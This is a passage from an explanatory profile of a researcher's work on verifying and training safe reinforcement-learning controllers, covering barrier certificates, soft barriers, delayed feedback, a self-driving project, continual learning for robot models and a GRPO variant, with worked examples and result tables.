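The verifier also needs the plant's equations. It can allow for disturbances if the model limits them. For example, POLAR verified a car with a small unknown error in its acceleration. But the quadrotor model has no wind and gives the controller the exact state, so the proof does not cover gusts or faulty sensors.

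Wang and colleagues expect the main obstacles to larger problems to be the number of state variables, the length of each control step and the number of steps. The networks are also still small. Sasaki and colleagues note that none in the 2026 competition has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons, although other programs can analyse larger networks when no physical system is attached.

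## What has he worked on since, and what has he said about AI safety?

POLAR checks a controller that is already trained. If the check fails, the engineer has to train another one, with little indication of what to change. From 2022 onwards, Huang and Zhu's group published methods that look for a safe controller during training. Huang has since moved further into reinforcement learning, including training robot and language models.

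### Training a controller together with its proof

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller and searched for its proof at the same time. They assumed that the engineer knows the form of the plant's equations but not every number in them. They looked for a barrier certificate to prove safety, as Huang had done as a student, and for a Lyapunov function to prove stability. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that never increases as the system moves.

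Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the controller, update the estimates of the unknown numbers, and work out which changes to the controller would earn more reward.
2. Search for a certificate for the current controller. If no candidate meets every condition, take the one that comes closest and record its shortfall, $c$.
3. Calculate how $c$ would change with each of the controller's parameters.
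4. Adjust the controller to increase the reward and reduce $c$.

Training stops when $c$ reaches zero. In a toy example, the plant is $\dot{x} = x + u$, the controller is $u = -\theta x$, and the only candidate certificate is $B = x^2 - 1$. $B$ changes at the rate $2(1-\theta)x^2$, which must not be positive. At $\theta = 0.4$ the coefficient of $x^2$ is 1.2, so the certificate fails by that amount. Each increase of 0.1 in $\theta$ reduces the shortfall by 0.2, until it reaches zero at $\theta = 1$. A verifier that reported only "no certificate found" would give the training program no basis for increasing $\theta$.

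A certificate found this way gives a guarantee that is certain and, unlike POLAR's, covers unlimited time. However, the guarantee applies to the plant with the estimated numbers. The estimates always converged to the true values in the experiments, but Wang and colleagues could not prove that they would. They suggest treating any remaining error as a disturbance if its size is known. The search can also miss an existing certificate, because it covers only certain kinds of polynomial.

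The researchers tested the method on four systems that needed five certificates in total, and it found all five. A standard reinforcement-learning method, with a search for certificates after every iteration, found one. The problems were small, and the controllers were polynomials rather than neural networks. The largest system had six state variables, but the researchers proved only its stability. The largest system they proved safe was a four-variable model of a car keeping to its lane.

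### Safety with a probability

The same group then stopped assuming that the equations are known. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) considers environments that are unknown and partly random. The usual approach in such cases is to penalise unsafe behaviour and keep the expected total penalty below a limit, but this can allow a crash if penalties are low the rest of the time.

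Their alternative trains one neural network to imitate the environment and another to act as a "soft barrier" $B$, with values between 0 and 1. The barrier should be 1 at every unsafe state, be at most some small number $\eta$ at every starting state, and never increase on average as the system moves. If it meets these conditions, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most $\eta$. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with 7p and plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 7% chance of ever reaching £1, since otherwise her average winnings would be positive.

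The theorem applies to the imitation of the environment. It holds for the real environment only with unlimited data and a barrier that meets the conditions, but training checks those conditions only on samples. For a practical estimate, the researchers measured the largest gap they saw between the imitation and the environment, enlarged the unsafe region by that amount and trained a new barrier.

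The table compares the method with PPO-L and FOCOPS, which limit expected cost. The safe rates come from 500 simulations per system, averaged over five training runs.

| System (state variables) | Soft barrier | PPO-L | FOCOPS | Estimated lower bound for soft barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random two-variable system (2) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Pole on a cart (4) | 100% | 89.3% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
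| Rocket landing (13) | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Drone avoiding an obstacle (13) | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93.2% |

The method could handle larger systems than the certified one, but its guarantee is much weaker. Even if the drone's bound is right, it allows for a collision in nearly 7% of flights. Wang and colleagues say they offer "no deterministic safety guarantee". Their paper on certified training had criticised other researchers' certificates for being tested only on samples, and the same criticism applies here. The method also assumes smooth motion, so it doesn't work for robots that make and break contact with the ground.

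### Learning to act on late information

Both methods assume that the controller receives the current state, but sensing, computing and sending signals all take time. At Northwestern, Huang had studied missed deadlines. Several of his recent papers deal with delays in reinforcement learning.

Suppose each observation reaches the agent, the program that is learning to act, 10 steps late. To work out the system's current state, the agent needs the last state it observed and the 10 actions it has taken since. If it chooses among three actions at each step, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible action histories for every observed state. With a delay of 20 steps, there are nearly 3.5 billion. The agent has to learn what to do in all these situations, so learning slows sharply as the delay grows.

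Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, had the agent learn an easier version of the task, with a shorter delay, alongside the real one. Every state reaches the agent eventually, so a program can reconstruct from a recorded run what the agent would have observed with a delay of, say, 5 steps. With that delay, there are only 243 action histories per observed state. The agent learns how valuable each action is under the short delay, then uses those values to train its policy for the long one. The finished policy needs only the late observations.

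In a fully predictable environment, the short delay can be zero, because the last observation and the actions since then determine the current state. In a random environment, the short-delay values are based on information that the agent will not have when it acts. A shorter delay then makes learning faster but can produce a worse policy.

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. The standard method learned nothing useful once the delay exceeded 20 steps, while theirs still performed well at 50. On nine simulated robot tasks with a 25-step delay, it scored highest on six, though the delay still greatly reduced its scores on some tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an agent trained without delay, it scored 0.25 at controlling a humanoid robot, and the next best method scored 0.12.

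The short delay was zero in all these tests, which makes the method very similar to an earlier one called BPQL. The researchers also tried short delays of 0 to 5 steps on noisy versions of the robot tasks, with a main delay of 50. Compared with zero, the best choice improved the score by 16% on one task, by 5% or less on five and not at all on three. Adjusting the short delay therefore seems to matter less than having an easier task to learn from.

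Another approach is to estimate the current state and act on the estimate. Most methods of this kind predict one step ahead, feed the prediction back in and repeat, so errors build up. For example, if each step added an error of 0.01 and enlarged the existing error by 10%, the error after 20 steps would be about 0.57. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025), for which Huang is the corresponding author, instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes the last observed state and the actions and rewards since then, and predicts all the missing states at once, so no prediction depends on an earlier one.

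In tests on simulated robots, the predictions were more accurate than those of step-by-step methods, and agents that used them earned more reward. Predicting 20 steps ahead at once is still harder than predicting one step, and no predictor can infer random events that happened after the last observation.

The transformer learns from recordings made without delays, but the agent still practises in a delayed environment. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, including Huang, 2025) removes the need for this practice. Its method learns entirely from recordings without delays, which suits simulators that leave delays out and machines that are dangerous to experiment on. It trains the predictor and the policy together, because if they learn separately, the policy can steer the system into states where the predictor is unreliable.

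The theory in these papers bounds how much reward an agent loses because of the delay, but it does not prove that the agent avoids unsafe states. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the certification of stability and learning with large delays among the open problems.

### The autonomous driving project

Delays are one example of a wider problem that Huang set out to study in a project on self-driving cars. The project ran from July 2024 to July 2026 with £162,000 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. According to the University of Southampton's *Cross-Layer Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, reinforcement learning can produce a planner that decides how a car behaves in complex traffic, but such planners often become unsafe when they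 move from simulation to a real car. The project description attributes this partly to uncertainty in the car's software and hardware, which designers of planners do not sufficiently consider.

The plan had four work packages:

1. Build simulated driving scenarios that include formal models of software and hardware uncertainty, based on real data.
2. Design reinforcement-learning methods that take this uncertainty into account.
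3. Take a given planner and calculate how much uncertainty it can tolerate.
4. Run experiments in the real world.

The third package was meant to find the limiting combinations of problems, where the planner could not tolerate more of one without less of another. For instance, a planner might cope with a delay of 100 milliseconds if no messages are lost, but with only 50 milliseconds if one message in ten is lost. An engineer could then compare those limits with what the car's computer can deliver.

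The list of research outputs on the university's project page is empty, so it does not show which papers came from the grant.

### Robot and language models

Two papers from 2026 apply reinforcement learning to much larger models. *CRL-VLA* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot. When such a model learns a new task, it often loses the ability to do earlier ones. Huang is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

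The paper gives a bound on how much the model's performance on old tasks can change:

$$|J_{\text{old}}(\pi^{\text{new}}) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi^{\text{old}})| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, M_{\text{old}}\, D_{\text{old}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{old}}$ is the expected total reward on the old tasks, and $\pi^{\text{old}}$ and $\pi^{\text{new}}$ are the policies before and after the new training. $D_{\text{old}}$ measures how far the policy's choices have moved on the old tasks. $M_{\text{old}}$ is the most that any single action on those tasks could gain or lose compared with the old policy's average. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

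A similar bound limits the improvement on new tasks, so a rule that prevents the policy from changing would also prevent it from learning. Zeng and colleagues therefore try to keep $M_{\text{old}}$ small while letting the policy change more for the new task. They freeze a copy of the network that estimated the value of old situations, and add a penalty during training when those estimates drift. A second network learns values for the new task. They also directly penalise changes to the model's actions in old situations. To do this, the method stores data from earlier tasks, although the paper's problem statement rules out access to such data.

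The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the fraction in front equals 19,800. If $M_{\text{old}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{old}}$ is 0.01, the bound allows a change of 198, even though no policy can earn a total of more than 100 if each step earns between 0 and 1. The bound is more useful as a guide to which quantities training should control.

The researchers tested two versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Version V preserves estimates of how good a situation is, and version Q preserves estimates of how good an action is in that situation. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best success rate to its final one.

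| Method | Final success, single-task setting | Forgetting, single-task setting | Final success, multi-task setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on each new task only | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Experience replay | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Train on old and new tasks together | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| CRL-VLA, version V | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CRL-VLA, version Q | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

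One of the versions came first in each setting, but the winner varied, so a user would need to know which to choose. The results also do not support the paper's claim of better "forward adaptation", meaning that earlier learning helps with later tasks. On that measure, two of the simpler methods scored 0.25 in the multi-task setting, while version V scored zero.

The other paper concerns language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, modified a popular training method, GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the words of the better-than-average answers more likely. Large changes can destabilise the model, so GRPO limits the ratio $w$ between a word's new probability and its old one. The usual limits are symmetric, such as 0.8 to 1.2.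 The new version, ATR-GRPO, uses the rule

$$w - 1 - \log w \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side is zero when $w = 1$ and grows as $w$ moves away from 1, but more slowly above 1 than below it. For $\delta = 0.02$, the allowed ratio runs from about 0.813 to 1.214, so a word's probability can fall by about 19% or rise by about 21% before the update stops pushing it further. The researchers used $\delta = 0.07$, which allows 0.671 to 1.422. The wider range above 1 makes it easier for promising but unlikely words to become more common. The expression also approximates a standard measure of how far the whole model has moved, which would take a lot of computation to calculate exactly.

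The rule depends only on $w$, so it is equivalent to ordinary limits with a particular uneven range. Its advantage is that one number sets both ends. On three sets of competition problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 23.4% correct with ATR-GRPO and 19.8% with GRPO's usual limits. When the researchers tuned GRPO's symmetric limits, its average rose to 22.6%. The remaining gap of 0.8 points is about the size of the variation between the three training runs for each method.

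Wu and colleagues describe their setting as reinforcement learning with "verified reward", in which a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. This is unrelated to formal verification. It checks one answer at a time and proves nothing about the model's other answers, and a model can earn the point with faulty reasoning.

### His stated views on safety

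Huang's stated positions on AI safety are technical, and he shares most of them with his co-authors. In their work on certified training, Wang and colleagues argue that a controller for a safety-critical system needs a formal certificate, not just tests on samples. They call limits on expected cost "soft" constraints because a system can meet them and still enter an unsafe region. The soft-barrier paper is more flexible and allows a probability of safety when the environment is unknown.

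A second theme is uncertainty. The driving project rests on the view that designers must account for the software and hardware that run a planner to make it safe enough. On his site, Huang says he is interested in verifying and designing learning algorithms for safety, security and robustness "under uncertain environments". He does not mention extinction risk, regulation or the alignment of general-purpose AI there.
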